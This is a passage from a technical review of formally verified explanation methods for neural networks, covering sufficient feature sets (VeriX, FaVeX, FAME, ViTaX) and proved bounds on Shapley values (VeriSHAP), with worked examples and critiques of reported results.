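| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| VeriX, sensitivity order, incomplete verifier | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| VeriX, random order, incomplete verifier | 467.4 | 100 | 400.2 | 816 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 | 452.9 | 8 |

With the sensitivity order and a complete verifier, VeriX kept 23% of the pixels on MNIST and 35% on GTSRB. A random order made the MNIST explanations 63% larger. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller set.

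The incomplete verifier, DeepPoly, propagates linear bounds without splitting into cases. With it, the average MNIST explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, but the average GTSRB explanation grew only from 357.0 to 385.2. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the radius, which was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. Bound propagation is usually tight enough to settle the query at 0.5%, but a radius of 5% often requires a complete search. DeepPoly didn't save any time on GTSRB.

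Anchors was much faster, but its explanations were larger and less reliable. Only 15 of its 100 GTSRB explanations kept the prediction through 1,000 overlays on other images, compared with 37 of 100 on MNIST. The paper's table lists 100% for VeriX, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the VeriX proofs cover brightness changes of at most 5% or 0.5%, while the test of Anchors replaced the whole background. VeriX explanations might also fail that test, and they would be larger if the proofs had to cover it.

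Running time grows quickly with the size of the network. At a radius of 3%, computing each explanation for a somewhat larger convolutional network took 83 minutes on MNIST and 3.6 hours on GTSRB. Most newer methods, such as VeriX+, FaVeX and FAME, are designed to reduce this time.

VeriX also works for networks that output a number, where it requires the output to move by at most a tolerance δ while the kept features stay fixed. Wu and colleagues applied this to their taxiway network, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images shrunk to 27 by 54 pixels. The kept pixels mostly follow the painted lines. Some explanations also include the empty area at the bottom centre of the image, probably because a line there would change the estimate. The proof guarantees that the estimate is stable but not that it is accurate. The network's average error was 0.82 metres,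 and a sufficient set can just as well explain a wrong estimate.

### How close is a set to the minimum?

A deletion run doesn't indicate how much smaller the minimum set might be. Bassan and Katz address this by running a second search alongside it for small contrastive sets. A set of features is contrastive if changing only those features can flip the predicted class. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, because otherwise all the features of some contrastive set would be free to change and could flip the prediction.

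A single feature that can flip the prediction must therefore be in every sufficient set. If two features can flip it together but not alone, every sufficient set contains at least one of them. Treat these pairs as the edges of a graph. The smallest set of features that touches every edge is a minimum vertex cover, and

$$\text{number of single features} + \text{size of the minimum vertex cover} \;\le\; \text{size of the minimum sufficient set}.$$

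The pairs exclude all the single features, so nothing is counted twice. An incomplete list of contrastive sets still gives a valid lower bound, so there is no need to check all 306,936 pairs of pixels in an MNIST image.

In the four-pixel example, no pixel can flip the prediction alone, but the strong pixel can flip it together with any one of the three weak pixels. The strong pixel belongs to all three of these pairs, so the lower bound is 1. If the deletion algorithm returns the strong pixel, the bound proves that no smaller sufficient set exists. If it returns the three weak pixels, the user learns that this set is at most three times the minimum size.

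Computing a minimum vertex cover can be slow, so Bassan and Katz use a greedy algorithm that finds a cover of at most twice the minimum size. The algorithm repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its ends to the cover. In the four-pixel example, it would add the strong pixel and one weak pixel, giving a cover of size 2. The true minimum is 1, so the size of this cover isn't a lower bound. The number of edges picked, which is half the size of the cover, is a valid lower bound. Bassan and Katz don't mention halving, and their reported ratios are guaranteed to hold only if their code does it.

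They tested the method on the 100 images in each dataset about which the network was least confident, because these tend to need larger explanations. The networks had hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, the free pixels could take any value, and each run was limited to an hour. On MNIST, the sets averaged at most 1.61 times the minimum size. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, the paper gives this ratio as 1.19 in the text and 1.23 in a table. Only 16% of the MNIST runs finished within the hour. In the others, the set was sufficient, but the algorithm hadn't yet tried to free every pixel.

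The contrastive sets also speed up the deletion run. The algorithm can keep the single features without testing them, and once it frees one member of a pair, it has to keep the other. Another shortcut reuses counterexamples by holding the free pixels at values that have already caused a misclassification and checking whether changing one more pixel can flip the prediction. This query is quick because only one pixel varies, and if the prediction flips, that pixel has to stay in the set. With these shortcuts and a binary search over the order, the method decided 40% more pixels within the hour than a reimplementation of Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm, and its sets were 10% smaller.

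Bassan and Katz also group the pixels into "bundles" and free or keep each bundle as a whole. On MNIST, every run then finished, and the average time fell from 3,265 seconds to 115. However, the resulting sets were much larger in pixels. The upper limit on their size rose from 1.61 to 5.13 times the minimum pixel set, although it was only 1.49 times the minimum for sets made of whole bundles. On Fashion-MNIST, where the pixel version already took just 141 seconds, bundles saved little time and raised the ratio from 1.23 to 1.62. Bassan and Katz found the bundled explanations easier to understand, but this was their own impression, not the result of a user study.

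### Several correct explanations for one prediction

The four-pixel example has exactly two minimal sets, the strong pixel alone and the three weak pixels together. They share no pixels, yet each provably fixes the prediction. Multiple minimal sets arise when features can replace each other, which is common in images because neighbouring pixels carry similar information.

More than one set of features can fix the same prediction. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) give an example in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, using a small tree-based model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. For one person, education and working hours are enough to fix the prediction of a lower income, and so are education and marital status. Someone who sees only the first set may conclude that marital status played no part.

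A feature's presence in one minimal set doesn't show that the prediction needs it, and its absence doesn't show that it is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues call the freed pixels "irrelevant", but they are irrelevant only while the kept pixels stay fixed. They suggest using size as a rough guide to which explanation to trust. A smaller set is easier to read and leaves more features free, but the proof for a larger set is just as valid.

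A feature belongs to every sufficient set if and only if changing it alone can flip the prediction, and a complete verifier can check this with one query. In the income example, education is indispensable because it is in both minimal sets. In the example network at ε = 1.5, changing either input alone can flip the prediction, so every sufficient set contains both, even though the exact EVA score of $x_1$ is zero.

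This also affects tests for bias. An explanation that includes a patient's skin tone doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it, since another sufficient set might leave it out. A direct test varies only skin tone, as La Malfa and colleagues did with protected words.

Showing that a feature belongs to no minimal set is much harder. The income example has only two minimal sets, and neither contains the person's family relationship, so that feature is irrelevant to the prediction. LIME and SHAP both gave it a non-zero score.

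Yu and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of minimal sets that contain it. Education gets 1, working hours and marital status get ½ each, and everything else gets 0. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes this share as an unbiased measure of influence. That seems too generous, because in the four-pixel example every pixel gets ½, although one of them can lower the margin three times as far as any other. Yu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection and offer a weighted version, in which a set of $k$ features contributes $1/k$ to each member instead of 1. The strong pixel then gets ½ and each weak one gets ⅙. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also combines the minimal sets into feature scores, but starts from properties the scores should have.

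Computing any of these scores exactly requires listing every minimal set, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Yu and colleagues stop the search early and compute the shares from the sets found so far. Each of those sets has a proof, but the scores are estimates.

### Proving that a change is not enough

ViTaX (Wang et al., 2026) lists sensitive pixels that can all change by up to ε without making the network prefer a rival class that the user chose.

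ViTaX ranks the pixels by the size of the rival score's gradient, from most to least sensitive. A binary search then finds the largest $k$ for which a verifier can prove that changing the top $k$ pixels cannot switch the prediction to the rival class. Binary search works here because if the top $k$ pixels are safe to change, any smaller number from the top of the ranking is safe too. For 784 pixels, the search takes about 10 queries, while VeriX needs one per pixel. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, ViTaX took 12 seconds per explanation and VeriX took 700.

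The two guarantees are closely related, because if changing the listed pixels can't produce the rival class, the remaining pixels are sufficient to rule it out. ViTaX is therefore similar to a deletion run that starts with the most sensitive pixels, stops at the first failure, and reports the free pixels instead of the kept ones.

The set sizes are easy to misread because a smaller VeriX set lets more pixels vary, while a smaller ViTaX set lets fewer vary. Wang and colleagues treat a small set as better for both methods and compare 121 pixels for ViTaX with 472 for VeriX on MNIST. But VeriX let the other 312 pixels vary, and its guarantee covers all nine rival classes. ViTaX let 121 pixels vary and its guarantee covers only one rival class, though it chose pixels that are harder to free.

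Loose bounds can also make the set smaller. On a smaller MNIST network, Wang and colleagues found that switching from an exact verifier to an approximate one reduced the average set from 130 pixels to 111. They suggest that the smaller set may be more critical. A simpler explanation is that the approximate verifier could prove less.

In the example network at ε = 0.5, the gradient of the rival score is $(2, 0)$, so ViTaX ranks $x_1$ first. However, $x_1$ has no effect on the margin, because the predicted class's score rises with $x_1$ at the same rate, which the ranking doesn't account for. Ranking by the gradient of the margin, $(0, 1)$, would put $x_2$ first.

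The second problem is that ViTaX's condition compares the lowest score of the predicted class with the highest score of the rival. With $x_1$ free, these are 2 and 3.7, so the condition fails and ViTaX returns an empty set. But changing $x_1$ can't flip the prediction. The condition fails because the two extreme scores occur at different inputs, although Wang and colleagues state that an empty set arises only when the network is not robust. Bounding the margin directly would give $\{x_1\}$.

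The pixels ViTaX lists also shouldn't be read as a sufficient set. When Wang and colleagues held them fixed and replaced the rest of the image with parts of images from the rival class, the prediction avoided the rival in only 70% of trials on traffic signs, compared with 93% for VeriX. ViTaX scored much higher on their fidelity measure, 0.78 against 0.10, but that measure gives higher scores to pixels that push the network towards the chosen rival, which VeriX doesn't search for.

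Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on networks with up to 694,000 parameters, taking about a minute per explanation. For these networks they used CP-Star, a verifier from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the results shouldn't count as proofs in the same sense as an exact verifier's.

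## Finding sufficient sets on larger networks

The deletion algorithm calls a verifier once for every feature, so the number of calls grows with the size of the input, and each call takes longer on a larger network. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, and on a large network a verifier can spend minutes on a single pixel without reaching an answer. Newer methods test many features in one call, reuse work from earlier calls, or settle for bounds that are faster to compute. Others change the network so that there is less to prove. All of these methods are designed to preserve the proof that the returned set is sufficient, but several give up the proof that it is minimal.

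### Testing features in batches

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced VeriX+, which replaces VeriX's one-by-one pass with a binary search. The search splits the ordered list of features in two and uses the verifier to check whether the whole first half can vary at once without changing the prediction. If so, a single call frees hundreds of pixels. If not, the algorithm splits that half again, down to single features if necessary, and then turns to the second half. With a complete verifier, the result is exactly the set that the one-by-one pass would return, because each feature in a batch that can vary together would also have passed its own test.

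The number of calls binary search saves depends on how many features are irrelevant. For 1,024 features, the one-by-one pass always takes 1,024 calls, while binary search takes 2 if every feature can vary and 1,535 if none can.

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm. When the first half fails, QuickXplain tries the second half before splitting either one. If the second half passes, QuickXplain frees it and searches only the first. This changes the order in which it frees features, so the final set can differ. For 1,024 features, QuickXplain takes between 11 and 2,046 calls.

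Two smaller changes also help. To verify a prediction, VeriX+ checks each rival class and can stop at the first failure, so it starts with the highest-scoring rival. Unlike VeriX, it also accounts for ε when it orders the pixels. It varies one pixel at a time within ε, computes a verified lower bound on the predicted class's score, and starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds.

| Version (each row builds on the one above, except the last) | MNIST pixels kept | MNIST time (s) | GTSRB pixels kept | GTSRB time (s) |
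|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 105.7 | 439 | 569.0 | 1,898 |
| Likeliest rival first | 105.7 | 399 | 569.0 | 1,313 |
| Binary search | 105.7 | 46 | 569.0 | 394 |
| Order from verified bounds | 100.8 | 42 | 355.8 | 251 |
| QuickXplain instead of binary search | 100.6 | 47 | 355.3 | 330 |

These figures are for small convolutional networks, with ε at 5% on MNIST and 1% on GTSRB. Binary search saved most of the time, and the new order removed most of the unnecessary pixels. With the old order, QuickXplain cut the GTSRB sets from 569 to 506 pixels. With the new order, it cuts them by only half a pixel and takes about 30% longer, so there is little reason to use it then.

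A weakness of the new order is that it depends only on the predicted class's score. In the example network at ε = 0.5, that score can fall to 2 when $x_1$ varies and to 2.5 when $x_2$ varies. VeriX+ would therefore try to free $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ has no effect on the margin. This doesn't change the result here, because $\{x_2\}$ is the only minimal set. De Palma and colleagues instead rank features by a lower bound on the margin. Computed with CROWN, this bound is 0.3 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ comes first. In their experiments, the difference was modest and neither order was always better. Ranking by the margin reduced the average set from 223 to 204 pixels on a small CIFAR-10 network, but on a large MNIST network the VeriX+ order gave 429 pixels, compared with 457 for the best margin-based order.

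### Carrying work over between queries

Consecutive queries in a deletion run are nearly identical, since the next one usually just frees one more feature. FaVeX, a system by De Palma and colleagues, uses this in two ways.

The first is to reuse the search tree. Branch and bound ends with a list of cases that each fix the signs of some neurons, and FaVeX starts the next query from that list. This is sound because the cases cover every possible input, whichever features are free.

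FaVeX also reuses failed attacks. When an attack finds no counterexample, it still ends at an altered input close to one. In the next query, FaVeX changes only the newly freed feature of this input, from 128 starting values in parallel. This attack searches only a small part of the perturbation set, but any counterexample it finds is valid. If it finds none, FaVeX runs the usual search.

Finally, FaVeX uses binary search only until a single feature first fails its test, then tests the rest one by one. The features that are easiest to free come first, so later batches would rarely pass.

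| Version (each row builds on the one above) | Small GTSRB network (s) | Small CIFAR-10 network (s) | Large CIFAR-10 network (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 688 | 468 | 6,869 |
| Binary search | 477 | 198 | 8,284 |
| Reused search trees | 275 | 111 | 8,231 |
| Restricted attack | 55 | 25 | 8,305 |
| One by one after the first failure (FaVeX) | 30 | 14 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, which have 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was 14 to 16 times as fast as binary search and returned sets of the same size. On the large network, which has 230,000 ReLUs, it was only 5% faster than the plain one-by-one pass. Reusing search trees made almost no difference there. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons, which makes a split that helps with one query unlikely to help with the next. Binary search was slower there than the one-by-one pass because most pixels had to stay in the set,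 so the search kept splitting batches down to single pixels. FaVeX did help on an MNIST network of the same design, where it took 4,447 seconds and the one-by-one pass took 7,980.

### When the verifier runs out of time

When the verifier cannot decide whether the prediction needs a feature, the usual deletion algorithm keeps it. On the large CIFAR-10 network, with 60 seconds per query and ε = 16/255, the algorithm took 25,487 seconds (about seven hours) per image and kept 731 of the 1,024 pixels. It found no counterexample for any of the 731, so a user could not tell which of them matter.

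De Palma and colleagues instead sort the features into those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. They let the undecided features keep varying in later queries. This gives the attack more features to change, so it finds counterexamples sooner and the query ends instead of running to the time limit. On the same images, the run took 6,533 seconds and found counterexamples for 467 pixels, with 266 undecided. Both runs used FaVeX, so the fourfold speedup comes from the new definition, not the algorithm. The results are averages over only three images.

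The explanation still contains 733 of the 1,024 pixels, including the undecided ones. The proof of sufficiency requires all 733 to stay fixed and covers changes only to the other 291.

A counterexample is also weaker evidence than in VeriX that a pixel needs to be in the explanation. Suppose the margin is 0.35, and three pixels can lower it by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The algorithm frees the first pixel, then runs out of time on the second. The usual algorithm would hold the second pixel fixed and free the third, because the first and third together lower the margin by only 0.3. The new definition leaves the second pixel free while testing the third. Together the three pixels can lower the margin by 0.5, so the attack finds a counterexample. The third pixel therefore stays in the explanation, even though the second alone is a sufficient set. Something similar happens in De Palma and colleagues'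 worked example, a breast-cancer classifier with nine inputs, where the eighth input moves from "irrelevant" to "counterexample" under the new definition. So the 467 pixels are good candidates for pixels that matter to the prediction, but they aren't part of a proved minimal set.

After the first undecided feature, a successful proof would also have to cover that feature, so few later features can be added to the irrelevant group. In practice this increased the size of the sets by less than 3%, probably because the features that are easiest to free had already been tested.

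### Freeing a whole batch from one bound

Testing every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing all those that pass is unsound, because features that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together. For example, suppose the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and each feature can range from 0.5 to 1.5. If only one feature varies, the margin never falls below 0.3, but if both vary, it can fall to −0.2.

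The reverse shortcut is sound: an algorithm can test every feature separately and keep all those that can flip the prediction alone.

*FAME* gets round the problem by reading more from the bounds than a yes or no. For each rival class $i$, CROWN produces a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Call its value at the original input the budget $B_i$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that feature $j$ can take away from it. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $c_{ij}$ is ε times the absolute value of the feature's coefficient. Leaving ties aside, a batch $A$ is safe to free if

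$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} < B_i \quad \text{for every rival } i.$$

With the margin $x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$, the budget is 0.8 and freeing either feature uses 0.5, so one feature can be freed but not both. In the example network at ε = 0.5, CROWN's function is $x_2 - 0.7$, which gives a budget of 0.3. Freeing $x_1$ uses none of it, but freeing $x_2$ would need 0.5. A single CROWN pass therefore finds the sufficient set $\{x_2\}$.

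Choosing the largest safe batch is a knapsack problem, because the batch should hold as many features as possible without exceeding any rival's budget. With two classes, there is only one budget, and picking the features that use the least of it first is optimal. With more classes, the problem is NP-hard, because a feature can use little of one rival's budget and much of another's. *FAME* uses a greedy rule that picks the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. For example, with budgets of 10 and 20, three features that use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) have largest shares of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The rule picks the third feature, then the first. Adding the second would bring the total against the first rival to 12, so it stays fixed. In a single round on four networks, this rule left 6 to 9 more features fixed on average than an exact solver did, but ran about ten times as fast.

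The budget can run out before the algorithm frees anything. At ε = 1.5, CROWN's function for the example network is −0.2 at the original input, even though the true margin there is 0.3. CROWN's lines are loose because they have to hold while every feature varies. *FAME* therefore computes bounds for perturbations that change at most $m$ features. These perturbations move the neurons less, so the lines are tighter, but the bounds only justify freeing batches of up to $m$ features. The algorithm tries different values of $m$, frees the largest batch it finds, and recomputes the bounds with those features free and at most $m$ others varying. It repeats this until no batch passes, then tests the remaining features individually.

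The sum needs to include the margin reductions from features freed in earlier rounds. With the margin $x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$, a first round frees $x_1$, and a second round that started its sum from zero would wrongly free $x_2$ as well. The pseudocode in *FAME* starts each round from an empty batch. It also checks the size limit before adding a feature, which allows $m + 1$ features. A final verifier call that varies all the free features together would catch either error.

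### How much smaller and faster FAME's sets are

*FAME* compares its sets with those of VeriX+ on four networks that Wu and colleagues trained. The table also includes the set sizes they reported for VeriX+ on these networks at the same values of ε.

| Network | VeriX+ size, Wu and colleagues | VeriX+ size, rerun for *FAME* | FAME size | VeriX+ time, rerun (s) | FAME time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
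| MNIST, fully connected | 180 | 280 | 225 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 101 | 160 | 122 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 334 | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 356 | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 7.4 |

The last row shows the best result, a smaller set found in a twenty-fifth of the time. *FAME* describes its sets as consistently smaller than VeriX+'s, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they are larger, at 333 pixels compared with 313. A single round of batch freeing on that network gave only 243 pixels, so repeating the rounds apparently made the set larger.

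On MNIST, whether FAME finds smaller sets than VeriX+ depends on which VeriX+ figures one uses. FAME's sets are about a fifth smaller than those from the VeriX+ rerun but 21–25% larger than the sizes Wu and colleagues reported. The evidence for a speedup is much clearer than the evidence for smaller sets.

A set from FAME is minimal only in the sense that CROWN cannot prove any further feature irrelevant. To get a truly minimal set, *FAME* passes the result to VeriX+ with an exact verifier. On the convolutional MNIST network, this reduced the average set from 122 pixels to 114 and brought the total time to 34 seconds. On the convolutional GTSRB network, it removed nothing and brought the total to 138 seconds, so VeriX+ spent nearly all of that time confirming that the set was already minimal.

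*FAME* also covers ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. At ε = 2/255, a single round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. *FAME* reports only 241 for the full pipeline and doesn't explain the drop, although the last step, which tests pixels individually, should only free more. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it leaves 783 pixels in the explanation.

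### Explaining a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each query by shrinking the network. Suppose a neuron's output stays between 0.9 and 1 throughout the perturbation set, and it feeds into the next layer with weight 2. One can delete the neuron and add the interval $[1.8, 2]$ to the next neuron's bias. This loses some precision, but the interval still contains every value the deleted neuron could contribute. Applying this to groups of neurons that behave alike produces a much smaller network, whose outputs are intervals that always contain the original network's scores.

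If the predicted class's interval stays above every rival's, the set is sufficient for the smaller network and therefore for the original one. If the intervals overlap, the cause may be a real counterexample or the lost precision. To find out which, the algorithm runs the smaller network's counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the algorithm restores some neurons and tries again.

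Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and two classes, using a simplified merging rule. With the second and third features fixed, the original network's scores lie in $[15, 22]$ and $[46, 55]$, so it always predicts the second class. After merging three neurons into one, the intervals widen to $[12, 28]$ and $[31, 59]$, which still don't overlap. With only the third feature fixed, the merged network's intervals become $[4, 28]$ and $[17, 59]$, which overlap, so the proof fails. Merging just two of the three neurons gives $[8, 22]$ and $[37, 55]$, which proves that the third feature alone is sufficient.

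Given enough time and a complete verifier, this method returns the same minimal set as the deletion algorithm. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB, where the average fell from 23,504 seconds to 10,235. The benefit is larger when time is short, because the method frees the easy features early, on the small network. With a limit of 100 seconds on MNIST, the average set had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the deletion algorithm. Gradually restoring neurons also worked better than using a network of one fixed size. Under the same limit, a network fixed at 10% of its neurons gave sets of 507 pixels, and one fixed at 50% gave 286.

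A user who stops the run early still has a sufficient set. The method reduces the time per query, not the number of queries, so it should combine well with testing features in batches.

### Training networks for shorter explanations

Training can reduce the part of the difficulty that comes from the network itself. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) trains networks to output a short sufficient set along with each prediction, and Bassan and colleagues cite it as one way to avoid the computational burden. Training doesn't prove that such a set is sufficient, but one verifier call can check it.

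Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered, also shortens explanations. Wu and colleagues compared two versions of a small MNIST network at ε = 5%. Adversarial training reduced the average set for correctly classified images from 177 pixels to 128, and lowered the network's accuracy from 93.76% to 92.85%.

These averages exclude images for which the network is locally robust, because their sufficient sets are empty. The share of such images rose from 4% to 52%. If each empty set is counted as zero pixels, the average falls from about 170 to 61. Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network has learned which pixels carry the key information. But the results would look much the same if 5% perturbations simply had less effect on this network, in which case a larger radius would return the missing pixels to the sufficient sets.

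Certified training goes further by optimising verified bounds during training, which Gowal and colleagues do with intervals. The large networks in De Palma and colleagues' experiments come from this line of research. They were trained for radii of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but the explanations used larger radii of 0.25 and 16/255. Although the networks were built to be easy to verify, explaining each image took more than an hour.

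### Models whose explanations are cheap to prove

Neural additive models go furthest in this direction, because the features' effects on the score add up exactly. For a prediction with a positive score $F(x)$, let $\Delta_j$ be the largest drop that feature $j$ can cause within the perturbation set. If the features vary independently, a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when

$$\sum_{j \notin S} \Delta_j \le F(x).$$

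Freeing the weakest features first therefore gives a minimum set, as in the four-pixel example. Bassan and colleagues get this order from verified intervals for the drops, then use a binary search to find where to stop. The search needs only about $\log_2 n$ queries to the whole model for $n$ features.

They compared this with the deletion algorithm, using either a fixed order or one based on sensitivity.

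| Dataset | Minimum set: size | Time (s) | Deletion, sensitivity order: size | Time (s) | Deletion, fixed order: size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 | 16.6 | 635 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 | 12.4 | 474 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 | 15.6 | 146 |

On FICO HELOC, a credit dataset, Bassan and colleagues' method returned much smaller sets than both alternatives but was slower, although they describe the gains in running time as substantial. They also tried replacing every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but α,β-CROWN could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC.

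However, a purely additive model cannot represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients. Refaeli and colleagues call such models highly restrictive and allow components that take several features at once. They report much higher accuracy than with standard additive models, but explanations become harder to find. Even if each component is limited to a small fixed number of features, finding a minimum sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as for a general network. Under standard assumptions, it can take exponentially many verifier queries.

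The first remedy is to look for a "strongly sufficient" set, for which the prediction must hold even if each component receives its own separate copy of the free features. Every such set is also sufficient in the ordinary sense. Because the copies are separate, the components' worst-case drops add up, and an integer program can search for the smallest set. A verifier computes lower and upper bounds on each drop, and the program runs once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds.

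In the example network, the smallest strongly sufficient set is the whole input, although $x_2$ alone is sufficient. The margin is the sum of two components, $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2)$ and $-\text{ReLU}(2x_1)$, minus 0.7. At ε = 0.5, freeing $x_1$ can lower each component by 1. One drop requires $x_1$ to fall and the other requires it to rise, so they can't happen together, but giving each component its own copy of $x_1$ allows both. The total drop of 2 exceeds the margin of 0.3, so $x_1$ must stay fixed. Freeing $x_2$ can lower the first component by 0.5, which also exceeds the margin, so $x_2$ must stay fixed too.

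On real data, Refaeli and colleagues found that strongly sufficient sets were still often much smaller than the ordinary sufficient sets that the deletion algorithm returned. When the components overlap only a little, a second algorithm avoids the separate copies and finds a true minimum set.

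## Computing proved bounds on Shapley values

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every combination of the other features, so computing it exactly takes far more computation than a gradient or an occlusion score. VeriSHAP, which Boetius and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies bound propagation to large groups of combinations at once and returns an interval that is certain to contain the value. With enough time, the interval shrinks to a single point. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has argued that Shapley values are not a good measure of importance, and proving what the values are doesn't resolve that question.

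### What a set of features is worth

The definition starts from a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". For a model with $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

If one adds the features in a random order, the fraction is the probability that the features before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added.

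VeriSHAP replaces absent features either with a fixed baseline, such as zero, or with values from each record in a background dataset, averaging the outputs across records.

For the example network, we can explain the margin at the input (1, 1) relative to a baseline of (0, 0). The margin is −0.7 with no features present or with $x_1$ alone, and 0.3 with $x_2$ alone or with both. Adding $x_1$ never changes the margin and adding $x_2$ always raises it by 1, so the Shapley values are 0 and 1. Explaining the score of the predicted class instead would give 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, although $x_1$ has no effect on which class is predicted here.

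Two features need only four evaluations, but each extra feature doubles the number. Exact computation is #P-hard for neural networks, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a formula is true and 0 if it is false, and $v$ averages over all true/false values of the absent features. Then $v(\emptyset)$ is the share of assignments that make the formula true. The Shapley values always add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, so anyone who could compute them quickly could also count the solutions quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any exist.

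### Bounding many combinations at once

VeriSHAP describes a combination by a mask, with $m_j = 1$ if feature $j$ keeps its original value and $m_j = 0$ if it takes the baseline value. Bound propagation needs a continuous set of inputs, so the algorithm lets each undecided $m_j$ take any value from 0 to 1, which blends the original and the baseline. Bounds that hold for all the blends also hold for the real combinations. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that including the blends loosens the bounds only marginally compared with the error from bound propagation itself.

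The algorithm then sorts the combinations into branches. A branch fixes some features as included and some as excluded, and leaves the rest undecided. At the start there is one branch with everything undecided. For each branch $B$, bound propagation gives a lower bound $\ell_B$ and an upper bound $u_B$ on the jump that feature $i$ causes, and

$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\, \ell_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\, u_B,$$

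where $\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of the combinations in the branch. Adding up these weights one by one would defeat the purpose, but there is a closed form. If the branch has decided $s$ features and included $r$ of them,

$$\Lambda_B = \int_0^1 t^r (1-t)^{s-r}\,dt = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The integral comes from another way of drawing a combination with the Shapley weights, in which we pick a probability $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then include each feature with probability $t$. The undecided features drop out of the integral, so a branch's weight doesn't depend on how many there are. The first split gives two branches of weight ½. Splitting the "included" branch again gives ⅓ for including a second feature and ⅙ for excluding it.

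In the example network, interval bounds on the jump from $x_2$ start out loose. While $x_1$ is undecided, the margin lies in $[-1.7, 2.3]$ with $x_2$ present and in $[-2.7, 1.3]$ with $x_2$ absent. Subtracting the intervals gives $[-3, 5]$, although the Shapley value is 1. After one split on $x_1$, each branch contains a single combination, and the jump is exactly 1 in both. The lower and upper bounds then both equal $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$. For $x_1$, the same procedure starts at $[-1, 1]$ and gives 0 after one split.

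In the worst case, the splitting continues until every branch holds one combination, where the bounds are exact. It can stop much sooner if the model is close to linear. For a linear model, feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount in every combination, and linear bound propagation computes that change without error, so the first pass gives the exact value. The example network is linear between the baseline and the input because both ReLUs stay active there, so CROWN would find the exact values, 0 and 1, without splitting.

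Running the procedure separately for each feature would repeat a lot of work, so the full algorithm bounds $v(S)$ and derives every feature's interval from one shared list of branches. When subtracting, it always pairs a lower bound with an upper bound, so the intervals remain correct, whereas EVA subtracts one upper bound from another. In the example, linear bounds put $v$ between −0.7 and 0.3, so both features start at $[-1, 1]$, and one split on $x_2$ settles both.

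The guarantee for linear models does not hold with this shortcut. If every feature has a non-zero weight and differs from its baseline, $v$ is never constant on a branch with an undecided feature, so computing the exact values requires splitting down to all $2^n$ combinations. The theorem for linear models covers only the version that bounds each jump directly, but Boetius and colleagues also use it to explain the speed of the full algorithm.

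### How far it scales

In the most striking result, VeriSHAP found exact Shapley values for an MNIST image of a "2" in 34 seconds on one GPU. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into an 8-by-8 grid, which gives 2<sup>64</sup> combinations of patches, and explained a small convolutional network's score for "4" using a baseline of zero. The overall pattern of the values was visible after 25 seconds.

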